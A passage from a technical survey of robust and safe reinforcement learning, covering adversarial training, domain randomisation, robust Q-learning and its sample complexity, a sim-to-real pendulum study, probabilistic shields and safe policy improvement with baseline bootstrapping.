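Jun Morimoto and Kenji Doya brought the worst-case approach into RL in 2005. The approach comes from H∞ control, which treats controller design as a game. The controller tries to minimise a cost function, while an adversary disturbs the system to increase it but is penalised for using more force. Xu and Tran (2025), in *Control Synthesis with Reinforcement Learning*, note that Morimoto and Doya explicitly accounted for disturbances and modelling errors, but had to make restrictive assumptions about the reward function and the strategies. H∞ games give strong guarantees, but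 according to *Taming the Adversary* (2026) they are intractable for all but low-dimensional systems.

*Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning* (2017), known as RARL, used deep learning to scale up the game. An agent controls a simulated robot while an adversary applies disturbing forces to it. Training alternates between improving the agent against a fixed adversary and improving the adversary against a fixed agent.

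*Adversary A3C for Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2019) adopts RARL's idea that forces can stand in for errors in mass or friction. Suppose the simulated cart weighs 1 kg but the real one weighs 1.2 kg. When the real cart accelerates at 2 m/s², it behaves like the simulated cart with an extra force of 0.4 newtons holding it back. An agent that has learned to cope with such forces may therefore cope with the heavier cart. The RARL experiments tested this by training agents with standard masses and then changing the friction and the mass of a pendulum or a robot's torso. For most combinations of mass and friction, the agents trained against an adversary received significantly more reward than the baseline.

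Adversarial training can be unstable. *Taming the Adversary* reports that the adversary can learn faster than the agent and then produce overly aggressive disturbances. The designer also has to choose how strong the adversary may be. *Adversary A3C for Robust Reinforcement Learning* tunes the adversary's strength by hand, so that the agent gets enough practice but can still do its task. Other methods let the adversary alter only the agent's actions, which limits the damage but is less suited to lasting errors in the dynamics.

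An adversary also gives only an upper bound on an agent's worst-case value, while a guarantee needs a lower bound. If the agent earns 80 on average against the worst disturbance the adversary has found, its true worst-case value is at most 80, and it may be lower because a worse disturbance may exist.

### Randomised simulators

Domain randomisation trains the agent in many simulators instead of against an adversary. At the start of each training episode, the program draws physical parameters such as mass and friction from a chosen range. It keeps them fixed until the episode ends, so an agent with memory can infer them from its first movements and adapt. *Sim-to-Real Powertrain Vibration Control via Model-Based Assisted Domain-Randomized Reinforcement Learning* (Yonezawa, Yonezawa and Kajiwara, 2026) lists successful uses in walking robots, drones, underwater vehicles and cranes.

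Domain randomisation trains an agent to maximise its average reward over a range of environments, whereas a robust method maximises its worst-case reward. Suppose a robot carries a light load in 95 per cent of episodes and a heavy one in the rest. A fast strategy earns 100 with the light load and 0 with the heavy one, while a careful strategy earns 90 with either. Domain randomisation selects the fast strategy because it averages 95, and a robust method selects the careful one because it never earns less than 90.

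If the range is too narrow, the real machine may lie outside it. Yonezawa and colleagues warn that too wide a range makes training unstable and tends to produce overly cautious strategies.

### Robust Q-learning

Distributionally robust RL keeps the worst-case goal of a robust MDP but learns from samples of a nominal model, such as a simulator. The agent looks for the strategy with the best worst-case value over an uncertainty set around the nominal model, which describes how far the real environment may differ from it. Unlike a set of confidence intervals, this set doesn't shrink with more samples, which only make the estimate of its centre more accurate.

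Wang and Zou (2021), in *Online Robust Reinforcement Learning with Model Uncertainty*, adapted Q-learning to a set called R-contamination. With probability 1 − R, the next state follows the nominal distribution p. With probability R, nature chooses it freely, so nature always picks the state with the lowest value. The worst-case average of the next value is

(1−R) Σ p(s′) V(s′) + R min over x of V(x).

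The user chooses R, but the algorithm does not require p. The algorithm works as follows in the reward form that *Statistical Convergence of Transformer Encoder-Accelerated Robust Reinforcement Learning* (Banerjee and Tsukamoto, 2026) uses.

1. In the current state s, take an action a, using any rule that keeps trying every action. Observe the reward r and the next state s′.
2. For every state x, set V(x) to the largest of its current estimates Q(x,a′).
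3. Update the estimate for the action just taken: Q(s,a) ← Q(s,a) + η [r + γ(1−R) V(s′) + γR min over x of V(x) − Q(s,a)].
4. Continue from s′.

With R = 0 this is ordinary Q-learning. In the earlier Q-learning example, with a reward of 1 and a next state worth 10, the estimate rose from 5 to 5.5. With R = 0.2 and a lowest state value of 0, the target falls from 10 to 1 + 0.9 × 0.8 × 10 = 8.2, and the estimate rises only to 5.32.

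Each update needs only one observed next state because the worst case is linear in p. Over many samples, the targets average to the right-hand side of the robust Bellman equation. Wang and Zou prove that the estimates converge to the optimal robust values under the usual conditions on η. They also bound the number of steps needed for an error of at most ε. The bound grows with 1/(μ(1−γ)⁵ε²), where μ is the share of steps the agent spends on its least-tried state-action pair. A further term depends on how quickly the agent's visits settle into a stable pattern. Apart from a constant factor, the bound matches a 2020 result for ordinary Q-learning, and the algorithm stores no more numbers than ordinary Q-learning does.

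The real environment lies in this set only if each real transition probability is at least 1 − R times the simulated one. With R = 0.1, a transition with a simulated probability of 0.5 must have a real probability of at least 0.45. The set allows for unexpected accidents, including jumps to states that the action could never reach in the simulator. But if the simulator contains a transition that cannot happen in reality, the real environment lies outside the set for every R below 1.

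Wang and Zou's main experiment has this feature. They trained agents on two standard tasks, crossing a frozen lake and balancing a pole, in a simulator that sometimes sent the agent to a random state. They then tested the agents without these jumps. Over 30 runs, robust Q-learning earned much more reward overall than ordinary Q-learning, and its advantage grew with the probability of a jump and with R. The theorem does not cover this test, so the result is evidence of robustness beyond what they proved.

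They also compared robust Q-learning with a version of RARL on a taxi task. In both methods, the agent prepared for an adversary that could sometimes send it to any state, and in the test it was sent to the state with the lowest value. Robust Q-learning earned more reward, and its results varied less during training. It computes the adversary's best choice directly, while RARL has to learn it.

Robust training can also lower the reward when the mismatch is small. *Model-Free Robust Average-Reward Reinforcement Learning* (2023) describes a robot that collects cans and finds one with probability 0.5 in the training model. When its battery is low, the ordinary strategy keeps searching and the robust one waits. The experiment measured each strategy's worst reward when the probability could differ from 0.5 by up to x. For small x, the ordinary strategy earned more. As x grew, its reward fell quickly,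 while the robust strategy's reward stayed stable and was eventually higher.

### Whether robust learning needs more data

The answer depends on which measure of distance from the nominal model defines the set. Total variation is half the L1 distance, so a radius σ of 0.2 corresponds to an L1 set with d = 0.4. The chi-square divergence between a distribution q and the nominal p is Σ p(s′)(1 − q(s′)/p(s′))². It measures each change relative to the nominal probability, so making a rare event slightly more likely counts as a large change.

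*The Curious Price of Distributional Robustness in Reinforcement Learning* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2023) gives the first matching upper and lower bounds for total variation, assuming a simulator that can sample any action in any state. Its algorithm estimates the nominal model from observed frequencies and then runs robust value iteration. *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Chi and colleagues, 2026) gives the same bounds for total variation and sharper ones for chi-square. The table leaves out constants and logarithms. Its last column compares each bound with ordinary learning for γ = 0.99, with σ = 0.2 for total variation and σ = 0.16 for chi-square.

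| Uncertainty set | Samples per state and action | Compared with ordinary learning |
|---|---|---|
| None (ordinary learning) | 1 / ((1−γ)³ε²) | 1 |
| Total variation | 1 / ((1−γ)² max(1−γ, σ) ε²) | 1/20 |
| Chi-square, lower bound | (1 + σ/(1−γ)) / ((1−γ)³ε²) | 17 |
| Chi-square, upper bound | (1 + max(√σ, σ)/(1−γ)) / ((1−γ)³ε²) | 41 |

The radii are comparable because every distribution in this chi-square set also lies in the total-variation set. By these formulas, the smaller chi-square set therefore requires at least 300 times as much data.

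Total variation uncertainty makes learning easier because it narrows the range of values. Nature can move a fifth of the probability to the worst state at every step, so no state can be much better than the worst one. With rewards between 0 and 1 and γ = 0.99, the values of two states can differ by up to 100 in an ordinary MDP, but by at most 1/(1 − 0.99 × 0.8) = 4.8 here. An error in the estimated probabilities therefore has less effect on the estimated values. However, this is a different problem from the ordinary MDP, because an agent that nature can send to the worst state about every five steps has little reason to plan far ahead.

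For chi-square sets, rare events cause the difficulty. Suppose an action fails once in 10,000 tries. With σ = 1, nature can raise the failure probability to 0.0101, about 100 times as high. A learner that samples the action 1,000 times has about a 90 per cent chance of seeing no failure, in which case it will conclude that the action never fails. Its estimate of the success rate is then wrong by 0.0001 in the nominal model and by 0.0101 in the worst case. Wang and Zou's one-sample update would not work here either, because a chi-square set around a single observed state contains only that state, so the update would be the same as in ordinary Q-learning.

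The bounds for chi-square match when σ is at least about 1 or at most about (1−γ)². For values in between, Chen and colleagues leave a gap of at most a factor of √(1/(1−γ)), which is 10 when γ = 0.99.

R-contamination is less cautious than total variation with the same radius. In the earlier example with next states worth 0, 5 and 10, the L1 set with d = 0.4 lowered the expected value from 5 to 3. R-contamination with R = 0.2 lowers it only to 4, if no other state is worth less than 0. (Wang and Zou prove that the total-variation set contains theirs, but then wrongly call it the less conservative of the two.)

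Some earlier results suggested that robust learning needs more data than ordinary learning. For tasks with a fixed length of H steps, *Improved Sample Complexity Bounds for Distributionally Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2023) gives an upper bound on the data needed for total variation that is H times the bound for ordinary learning. But an upper bound cannot show that the additional data is necessary.

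### A controller that worked only in simulation

In October 2025, Xu and Tran published a test of model mismatch on a physical system, a pendulum that a motorised cart keeps upright. They trained one neural network on a detailed model of their laboratory equipment and another on a simplified linear model that leaves out friction. Both networks had the same design, and both received one point of reward for every hundredth of a second that the cart was within 0.2 metres of the centre and the pendulum was within 0.2 radians (about 11 degrees) of upright. Training ended for each network when it could balance the pendulum for about 20 seconds.

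Both controllers worked in simulation. The controller from the linear model even balanced the pendulum when Xu and Tran simulated it on the detailed model, although the cart moved slightly past the 0.2-metre limit. They then ran each controller five times on the real equipment.

The controller from the linear model failed in three of five runs, after about 5, 4 and 30 seconds. In the other two, it kept the pendulum up for more than 40 seconds, but the cart shook constantly. The controller from the detailed model stabilised the pendulum, even after taps that tilted it by about 14 degrees, further than training had allowed.

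Xu and Tran also simulated both controllers on the detailed model from 80,979 starting conditions. The controller from the detailed model succeeded from 57 per cent of them and the other from 20 per cent. These figures are useful only for comparing the two controllers, because most of the starting conditions were near earlier successes. A sensitivity analysis suggested that one of the main likely causes of the failures was the damping of the cart's movement, which the linear model omits.

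The study trained only one network per model and ran each network five times, so luck in training may explain part of the difference. Neither network had any robust training, so the study does not show whether an adversary or randomised friction would have helped the network trained on the simple model to succeed. It does show that a controller can pass a test in a fairly accurate simulator and still fail on the machine.

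### Where neural networks break the proof

The convergence proof for robust Q-learning relies on a table with a separate entry for each state and action. Changing one entry does not affect the others, and each application of the robust Bellman equation shrinks the largest error. In a neural network, one update changes the values of many states, and errors can grow.

A linear model with a single weight w shows this. Suppose it gives one state the value w and the next state the value 2w. There are no rewards, so both true values are 0. If γ = 0.9, the target for the first state is 1.8w. With η = 0.1, updating only this state multiplies w by 1.08 each time. Starting from 1, w reaches about 2,200 after 100 updates. Updating both states in the right proportions would prevent this. But a robust learner is especially prone to this problem, because its samples come from the nominal model while the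 values it learns are for the worst model.

The other steps of the proof fail too. The bound on the number of samples requires the agent to try every action in every state many times, but in a continuous space it may never visit the same state twice. The update also needs the lowest value over all states, and a search through a neural network's inputs may miss it.

Wang and Zou give a guarantee for values that are weighted sums of fixed features. It covers only the evaluation of a given strategy, and their method replaces the exact worst case with a smooth approximation. They prove only that the learner approaches a point where small changes to the weights no longer help, which may not be the best solution.

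One way to keep the proof is to use the network only where its errors do limited harm. Banerjee and Tsukamoto train a language model to predict a table of values from a written description of a maze, then start robust Q-learning from that table. A poor prediction slows learning but does not stop it from converging. They find the standard error bound too loose to be useful, so they calculate a tighter one from how learning went on earlier tasks. The tighter bound holds with a chosen probability if the new task is statistically like the earlier ones.

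### A model-based controller with a learned correction

Yonezawa and colleagues limit the network's role in a different way. They control vibration in a model of a car's powertrain, where a small gap between parts, called backlash, causes shocks when the parts collide. A conventional controller, designed from a linear model, supplies the main command. A neural network adds a correction, which it learns in simulators whose masses, damping and backlash vary by up to 50 per cent. The researchers trained five networks and ran them on a test bench without further tuning. The table gives the average tracking error (lower is better).

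| Test | No control | Conventional only | Learned only | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation, nominal model | 2.69 | 0.59 | 0.98 | 0.80 |
| Simulation, 100 random models | 2.03 | 0.65 | 0.95 | 0.70 |
| Simulation, 256 extreme combinations | 3.60 | 1.67 | 1.48 | 1.09 |
| Test bench, backlash 5 mm | 0.74 | 0.26 | 0.40 | 0.23 |
| Test bench, backlash 7.5 mm | 1.12 | 0.37 | 0.55 | 0.36 |

The conventional controller is best when its model is right, and also on average over the random models. The combination is better at the extremes, and its error varies less between models. On the test bench, the combination's error is 11 per cent lower than the conventional controller's in one case and 2 per cent lower in the other, so most of the performance comes from the conventional part.

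The system also has a stability proof. The network's output cannot exceed a fixed limit, so the correction acts like a bounded disturbance on a controller that is already stable. If the outside disturbances and the model error are bounded too, the system ends up in a region whose size Yonezawa and colleagues can calculate in advance. The proof guarantees that the system's motion stays bounded, but not that the network reduces vibration, because it would hold for any network with the same output limit. The bound on the model error holds only within the normal operating range, so the calculated region has to lie inside that range.

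### The case for tested robustness

The main defence of empirical methods is that they work on systems no exact method can handle. A typical model of a flying quadrotor has ten state variables. Dividing each into only ten values gives ten billion states, and robust value iteration would have to solve a worst-case problem for every action in every state at each iteration.

Exact methods for continuous systems have a similar limit. Cho, Tsukamoto and Tran (2025), in *Contraction-Aware Reinforcement Learning for Nonlinear Control with Statistical Robustness*, discuss methods that prove a robot will converge to its planned path. The computation for one common version grows exponentially with the number of dimensions. Their learned controller, by contrast, ran on a simulated ten-dimensional quadrotor and on three real robots (wheeled, flapping-wing and six-legged). They prove that an optimal strategy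 for their reward makes the robot converge to the path, but training is not guaranteed to find such a strategy.

Defenders can add that a proof is only as reliable as the model it assumes. Control theory can prove that a controller stabilises a linear model like Xu and Tran's, but such a proof would not have revealed the missing friction, which showed up within a few minutes of running the real cart.

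However, tests cover only the conditions that someone tried. Yonezawa and colleagues found that their combined controller suppressed overshoot less well on the test bench than in simulation, and they suspect that the bench had friction and spring effects missing from the simulators. Their 256 extreme combinations are a demanding test, but in a nonlinear system the worst case may lie between the extremes. Random tests can support a statistical claim. If a controller passes all 500 of 500 independent random tests, its failure rate is below 0.6 per cent with 95 per cent confidence, provided the conditions in use follow the same distribution as the tests.

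## Restricting a learner: shields and safe policy improvement, 2015 to 2026

Researchers can compute limits for a learner to work within even if they cannot prove anything about its final strategy. A shield blocks actions that are too likely to end in an accident. Safe policy improvement starts from a strategy already in use and changes it only where there is enough data.

### Permissive strategies and the first shields

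Synthesis usually returns one action for each state, which leaves a learner nothing to choose. A permissive strategy allows a set of actions in each state, and the agent meets the goal whichever it picks. In 2015 Klaus Dräger and colleagues computed such strategies for MDPs with exactly known probabilities. A learner can then search the allowed actions for the highest reward.

Mohammed Alshiekh and colleagues introduced a similar idea to RL in 2018 as shielding. They compute the shield by solving a game built from a temporal-logic safety requirement and an abstract model of the environment. The shield allows an action only if the agent can still be sure of avoiding all bad states afterwards, and replaces any other action with an allowed one. The agent therefore never reaches a bad state, and the shield never interferes with an agent that would have been safe without it.

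This rule is too strict for many random environments. On a slippery floor, nearly every action carries a small risk of a fall, so the shield may block nearly all of them.

### Allowing some risk

In 2020 Nils Jansen and colleagues proposed probabilistic shields, which tolerate some risk. The danger of an action is the probability of ever reaching a bad state if the agent takes this action and then acts as safely as possible. As Heck, Macák and colleagues (2026) explain in *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs*, the shield compares each action with the safest one available. It allows an action if

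δ × (danger of the action) ≤ danger of the safest action,

where δ lies between 0 and 1. Suppose a robot on an icy path can crawl, walk or run, and δ = 0.5. Crawling has a danger of 0.02, so the limit is 0.02/0.5 = 0.04.

| Action | Probability of staying safe | Danger | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crawl | 0.98 | 0.02 | Allowed |
| Walk | 0.97 | 0.03 | Allowed |
| Run | 0.90 | 0.10 | Blocked |

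With δ = 1 the robot could only crawl, and with δ = 0.1 it could also run. If crawling had no danger, the limit would be 0 for every positive δ, and the shield would be as strict as Alshiekh's. The limit was 0 in all of Heck and colleagues' benchmarks, so they also tested a version that allows a fixed amount of danger above the minimum.

Neither version limits the risk of a whole run, because both assume that the agent will act as safely as possible from the next step on. For example, a robot has to pass three crossings. At each of the first two, it can take a harmless detour or a shortcut that causes an accident with probability 0.1. At the third, it cannot avoid a risk of 0.1. At each of the first two crossings, the shield calculates an accident risk of 0.1 for the detour and 0.19 for the shortcut, so with δ = 0.5 it allows both shortcuts. A robot that takes both has an accident with probability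 0.271. If the limit for the whole run is 0.2, the robot may take either shortcut but not both, so the shield has to record whether the robot took the first.

Memory does not fully solve the problem. Heck and colleagues prove that for any limit strictly between 0 and 1, there are environments in which no shield can both enforce the limit and leave every safe agent alone. Suppose a coin toss sends the robot left or right. On each side it can take a harmless action or a reckless one that is certain to cause an accident, and the limit is 0.5. An agent that is reckless on only one side stays within the limit, but an agent that is reckless on both always has an accident. If the robot is on the left and proposes the reckless action, the run so far doesn't show which kind of agent it is. If the shield blocks the action, it interferes with the safe agent that is reckless only on the left. If it allows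 the action, it has to block the reckless action on the right to enforce the limit, which interferes with the safe agent that is reckless only there.

Heck and colleagues therefore build shields that enforce the limit and allow as much as they can. Each shield starts by allowing only the safest actions. It then goes through a log of the agent's choices and allows each one if the worst combination of all allowed choices still stays within the limit. In the coin example, the shield allows whichever reckless action comes first in the log and keeps the other blocked.

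The shield can also grow while the agent is in use, but only between runs. If it changed during a run, it would permit the reckless action on whichever side the coin flip selected, and every run would end in an accident.

One benchmark is a power manager that serves requests until its battery runs out. Without a shield, a greedy agent reached a bad state with probability 0.479. The additive shield allowed everything the agent proposed at limits of 0.01, 0.05 and 0.2, so the probability did not change. At the same limits, the shield that grew between runs reduced the probability to 0.010, 0.047 and 0.062 and allowed 79, 84 and 87 per cent of the agent's choices. The strict shield allowed 77 per cent. The difference was larger in a drone model with a limit of 0.2, where the growing shield allowed 54 per cent and the strict shield allowed 21 per cent. The growing shield could check at least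 700 choices per second in every test.

### When the shield's model is wrong

All these shields assume that the model is correct. Suppose the ice is smoother than the engineer thought, and the true danger of walking is 0.20 instead of 0.03. The shield still allows walking, so an agent that earns more by moving faster will walk, and will fall far more often than the model predicts.

Because the rule compares actions, an error about one action can also change the decision about another. If the model puts the danger of crawling at 0.10 instead of 0.02, the limit rises from 0.04 to 0.20 and the shield allows running, even though the model's estimate for running is correct.

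Errors in the other direction can last longer. If running is in fact as safe as walking, the shield blocks it needlessly, and an agent that tries only allowed actions will never collect the data to correct the error.

A shield can account for uncertainty by using an interval for each probability. Suppose the probability that an action is dangerous lies between 0.1 and 0.3, and the limit is 0.2. A robust shield uses the upper bound and blocks the action, while an optimistic shield uses the lower bound and allows it. The robust shield is safer if the interval is correct, but it can block almost every action when the intervals are wide.

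*Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues, 2026) presents a shield for robust MDPs that admits exactly the safe strategies, and combines it with sampling methods that learn the transition probabilities with PAC guarantees. This need not contradict the coin example, whose argument covers only shields that receive nothing beyond the current run and the proposed action. In 2025, Hamel-De le Court and two co-authors had built the safety constraint into an enlarged MDP. If an agent had to commit before the toss to how much risk it would take on each side, the shield would receive the information it lacks in the coin example.

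### Robust permissive synthesis

In *Optimization-Based Robust Permissive Synthesis for Interval MDPs*, Huynh, Parker and Feng (2025) look for the permissive strategy that allows the most actions while meeting a requirement in every model within the intervals. In their example, a robot can use a fast action that reaches the goal with probability 0.78, or a medium action that it must use twice. If each probability may be off by 0.1, the fast action still succeeds with probability at least 0.68. For a required probability of 0.65, the best permissive strategy allows only the fast action. It allows both actions if the requirement falls to 0.6 or the possible error shrinks to 0.05.

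They find this strategy with a mixed-integer linear program, which maximises a linear expression in which some variables must be whole numbers. Each action in each state has a variable y, which is 1 if the strategy allows the action and 0 otherwise. Each state has a variable x, a lower bound on its worst-case probability of success. The program maximises the sum of the y's under two main conditions. At the start state, x must be at least the required probability. In every state except the goal, x may not exceed the worst-case average of the next states' x for any allowed action.

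The simplest way to write the worst case is to list the corners of each uncertainty set, but there can be exponentially many. A second version uses linear-programming duality to replace the list with constraints whose number grows linearly with the number of transitions. Both versions find equally permissive strategies. The table gives the share of available actions that each strategy allows in states with a choice, for the largest model of each benchmark.

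| Benchmark | States | Single robust strategy | Permissive strategy | Time with corners | Time with duality |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft collision avoidance | 640 | 26% | 99% | 145 s | 4 s |
| Vehicle navigation | 567 | 33% | 97% | 2,565 s | 4,030 s |
| Obstacle navigation | 113,036 | 24% | 74% | 3 s | 15 s |
| Warehouse | 11,012 | 50% | 99.98% | 0.7 s | 3 s |

The aircraft model has many successors per action, so listing the corners takes 2.8 million constraints, compared with 60,163 for the dual version. The number of states predicts computing time poorly. In vehicle navigation, going from 279 to 567 states raised the computing time when listing corners from 0.6 seconds to 43 minutes.

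Unlike the rule for the icy path, this requirement applies to the whole run from the start state, so accumulated risk cannot violate it. However, this approach excludes some safe strategies. In the coin example, the program would allow the reckless action on one side only.

### Learning the model behind the shield

Huynh and colleagues take the intervals as given, whereas Brorholt, Galesloot and colleagues learn them in a grey-box setting while the shield is in use (*Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, 2026).

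1. Q-learning picks the best action among those the shield allows. In 5 per cent of steps, the agent instead takes a random action, which may be a blocked one.
2. The program counts how often each action leads to each next state.
3. After every 1,000 episodes, it turns the counts into intervals, and PRISM computes a new shield from them.
4. The new shield allows an action if, in the worst case, the agent can still stay safe for the next 100 steps with probability at least 0.95. If no action passes, it allows those within 0.01 of the safest.

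The random steps allow the agent to discover that a blocked action is safe, but the shield gives no protection during them. When Brorholt and colleagues limited the random steps to allowed actions, the agent stopped exploring once the shield had found one acceptable route, and it missed better routes in two of the five environments.

They ran each configuration 100 times. One environment offers a safe road and a more rewarding road with a risk of slipping. Without a shield, the final strategy took the risky road, and 40.1 per cent of its episodes were unsafe. With the adaptive shield, no episodes were unsafe, but the reward fell from 9.57 to 5.12. In another environment, where the agent collects rewards near a gravity well, the shield reduced the share of unsafe episodes from 99.2 to 3.9 per cent and the reward from 30.35 to 8.27.

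In the aircraft environment, 8.3 per cent of episodes were unsafe, although the shield's threshold was 5 per cent. The other plane moves at random and its behaviour takes a lot of data to learn, so the shield mostly had to use its fallback rule. The threshold therefore does not bound how often the final strategy is unsafe. The default method for computing the intervals also has no PAC guarantee. PAC intervals need more data, and in some tests they stayed too wide to be useful.

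The number of steps the shield looks ahead also affects safety and reward. On the two roads, a shield that looked at most 75 steps ahead let the agent take the risky road, and again 40.1 per cent of episodes were unsafe. Near the gravity well, raising the number of steps from 6 to 200 reduced the share of unsafe episodes from 47.1 to 1.5 per cent, but the reward fell from 24.61 to 1.24.

### Improving on a known strategy

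In a clinical trial or on a farm, it can take years to see how a new strategy performs, so a learner may have to work with existing records. In safe policy improvement, the learner starts with a fixed data set and the baseline, which is the strategy used to collect the data. The learner must return a strategy that, with probability at least 1 − δ, has a value in the true environment of at least the baseline's value minus ζ, the loss the user is willing to accept.

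Simply solving the model estimated from the data is risky if the baseline rarely takes some actions, because a few lucky results can make one of those actions look excellent, as with the delivery robot's short route.

Ordinary robust planning has a different weakness, because it maximises the new strategy's worst case without regard to the baseline. *Safe Policy Improvement by Minimizing Robust Baseline Regret* (2016) instead proposes maximising the new strategy's smallest improvement over the baseline across all possible models. Keeping the baseline gives an improvement of 0 in every model, so the maximum is never negative. However, finding such a strategy is NP-hard.

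### Baseline bootstrapping

Laroche, Trichelair and Tachet des Combes (2017) introduced a simpler method, SPIBB, in *Safe Policy Improvement with Baseline Bootstrapping*. The user chooses a threshold N. If the data contain fewer than N tries of an action in a state, the new strategy takes that action with the same probability as the baseline. The remaining probability goes to the action with the highest estimated value among those tried at least N times in that state.

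Suppose a state has four actions and N = 20.

| Action | Tries | Estimated value | Baseline | SPIBB | Looser variant | Estimated model alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50 | 4 | 0.50 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| B | 30 | 6 | 0.30 | 0.80 | 0.95 | 0 |
| C | 15 | 2 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0 | 0 |
| D | 5 | 10 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 1 |

If a learner relies on the estimated model, it always chooses D, based on five tries. SPIBB keeps the baseline's probabilities for C and D and moves A's probability to B. The looser variant may take a rarely tried action less often than the baseline, but never more often. Policy iteration repeats this step in every state until the strategy stops changing.

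For S states, A actions per state and a largest possible value of V_max, Laroche and colleagues prove that SPIBB's loss against the baseline is at most

ζ = (4 V_max / (1−γ)) √((2/N) ln(2SA · 2^S / δ)) − G

with probability at least 1 − δ. The first term allows for errors in the estimated probabilities. G is the amount by which the new strategy beats the baseline in the estimated model. The proof does not cover the looser variant.

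Laroche and colleagues tested the method on a grid with 25 states and four actions, where the baseline had a value of 0.4 and the best strategy 0.6. They generated 100,000 random data sets and measured the average result and the worst 1 per cent. Solving the estimated model beat the baseline on average, but its worst results were far below it, sometimes even with large data sets. Robust planning did even worse. Its strategies stayed in the middle of the grid, where data were plentiful, rather than heading for the goal. With N = 20, SPIBB stayed safe even in the worst 1 per cent and came close to the best strategy on large data sets.

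The formula does not explain this success. For this grid with N = 20, γ = 0.95 and δ = 0.1, the first term is about 126, although no strategy can have a value above 1. Reducing that term to 0.1 would require an N of about 32 million. In practice, users therefore tune N, and the theorem then gives no useful guarantee for the result.

SPIBB's advantage also depends on how good the baseline is. On random MDPs with 50 states and a poor baseline, solving the estimated model was safe and gave better results, while SPIBB was too cautious on small data sets. With a nearly optimal baseline, only the two SPIBB versions avoided large losses in the worst 1 per cent.

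Laroche and colleagues also combined the method with a neural network to steer a simulated helicopter. Because the states are continuous, they replaced the counts with a measure of how many similar states the data contain. Ordinary deep Q-learning performed considerably worse than the baseline on average. The SPIBB version improved average performance for thresholds of 1 or more, and performance in the worst 10 per cent of runs for thresholds of 8 or more.

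Two later papers relax the method. *Safe Policy Improvement with an Estimated Baseline Policy* (Simão, Laroche and Tachet des Combes, 2019) proves that a guarantee still holds if the learner must estimate the baseline from the data. *Safe Policy Improvement with Soft Baseline Bootstrapping* (Nadjahi, Laroche and Tachet des Combes, 2019) replaces the sharp threshold with a limit on change that depends on the model's uncertainty at each point. However, the guarantee for this softer version relies on an assumption that rarely holds, according to *More for Less* (Wienhöft, Suilen and colleagues, 2023).

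### Two successors for every choice

The bound contains the factor 2^S because the radius of the L1 ball around each estimated distribution grows with the number of successors. A learner that does not know the successors has to allow for all S states. Wienhöft and colleagues remove this factor by replacing each transition with a series of transitions that have at most two successors each.

Suppose an action leads to states 1, 2 and 3 with probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. In the transformed model, it leads to state 1 with probability 0.5 and to an auxiliary state with probability 0.5. From there, the agent moves to state 2 with probability 0.3/0.5 = 0.6 and to state 3 with probability 0.4. The overall probability of state 3 is still 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2. Auxiliary states give no reward and apply no discount, so every strategy has the same value in both models.

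The data change in the same way. If 100 samples contain 50, 30 and 20 visits to the three states, the first question has 100 answers, 50 of them yes, and the second has 50 answers, 30 of them yes. The estimated probabilities stay the same.

After the transformation, every choice has at most two successors, but the model has more states, up to S²A. In the bound, ln(8S²A²/δ) replaces ln(2SA · 2^S/δ), so the number of samples required grows with the logarithm of S instead of with S. The transformation is only part of the proof, and the SPIBB algorithm is unchanged.

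The table gives the threshold N that these formulas require for four actions, V_max = 1, γ = 0.95, δ = 0.1 and ζ = 0.1, without counting any benefit from G.

| States | Original bound | Two-successor bound | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 32 million | 17 million | 1.8 |
| 100 | 100 million | 21 million | 4.8 |
| 1,000 | 902 million | 27 million | 34 |

Wienhöft and colleagues report a tenfold saving for about 100 states, but their formulas give this factor only at about 250 states. Another of their bounds computes the interval for each yes-or-no probability from a beta distribution, assuming all values are equally likely beforehand. This bound reduces N further, but for 100 states N is still above 10 million, which they call infeasible in practice.

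Much of the saving comes from not having to know the successors. If the learner knew that each action had at most four successors, the original bound would contain 2^4 instead of 2^S. It would then require about 15 million samples for 100 states, fewer than the two-successor formula requires.

Wienhöft and colleagues tested the new bounds on the 25-state grid, a 25-state model of a boat near a waterfall and a resource-gathering task with 376 states. They chose a practical threshold for SPIBB, computed the loss ζ it guarantees, and then found the lower thresholds that give the same guarantee under the new bounds. They ran each experiment 1,000 times. With lower thresholds, the learner can change more of the baseline, so it starts to improve sooner. On the grid, the beta version began to beat the baseline with about half as much data as the original needed. The comparison is fair because all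 versions have the same guarantee, but the guaranteed loss is much too large to reassure a user.

### Bounding danger and bounding loss

A shield limits how often something bad happens, but it does not ensure that the agent achieves anything. A robot that never moves may satisfy it. Safe policy improvement limits how much reward the agent can lose against the baseline. If the baseline is dangerous, the new strategy may be just as dangerous. It may even cause more accidents if it earns enough reward elsewhere to offset them.

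| | Shield | Safe policy improvement |
|---|---|---|
| What it limits | Probability of reaching a bad state | Loss of reward against the baseline |
| What the user supplies | Bad states, a risk limit and a model or data | A data set and, if known, the baseline |
| With very little data | A robust shield blocks most actions | The learner copies the baseline |

Galesloot, Rhemrev and Jansen (2026), in *Robust Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning*, combine shielding with safe policy improvement. They compute an interval for each transition probability from the fixed data set, assuming that the possible successors are known. The shield allows an action if, even in the worst case, the probability that the agent can still reach a target without entering an unsafe state is above 1 − θ. They then remove the blocked actions from the baseline policy and divide their probability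 equally among the allowed ones. SPIBB starts from this shielded baseline and is not allowed to restore the blocked actions.

Combining SPIBB with a shield changes both guarantees. SPIBB's guarantee now limits the loss relative to the shielded baseline, which may earn less than the original if the shield blocks profitable actions. The shield ensures with high probability that a sufficiently safe continuation exists after every allowed action. Like the rule for the icy path, it does not account for risks the agent has already taken, so it does not limit the risk of a whole run to θ.

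Galesloot and colleagues ran 1,000 trials on each of four benchmarks. With small data sets, the shielded versions earned more both on average and in the worst 1 per cent of trials. In a simplified Pacman game with 118,000 states, the worst 1 per cent of shielded trials did better than the average unshielded trial at every data size. On a frozen lake, the shielded versions trained on small data sets avoided the holes but never reached the goal. The unshielded versions also failed to reach the goal, and they took unsafe actions.

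The SPIBB threshold in these tests was only three or seven tries, too low for the bound on loss to be useful in practice. The risk limit θ was also hard to set. Galesloot and colleagues chose values that suited small data sets, where wide intervals make the shield strict. As the data grew and the intervals narrowed, the same limit allowed more actions, and in some benchmarks the shielded baseline got worse.

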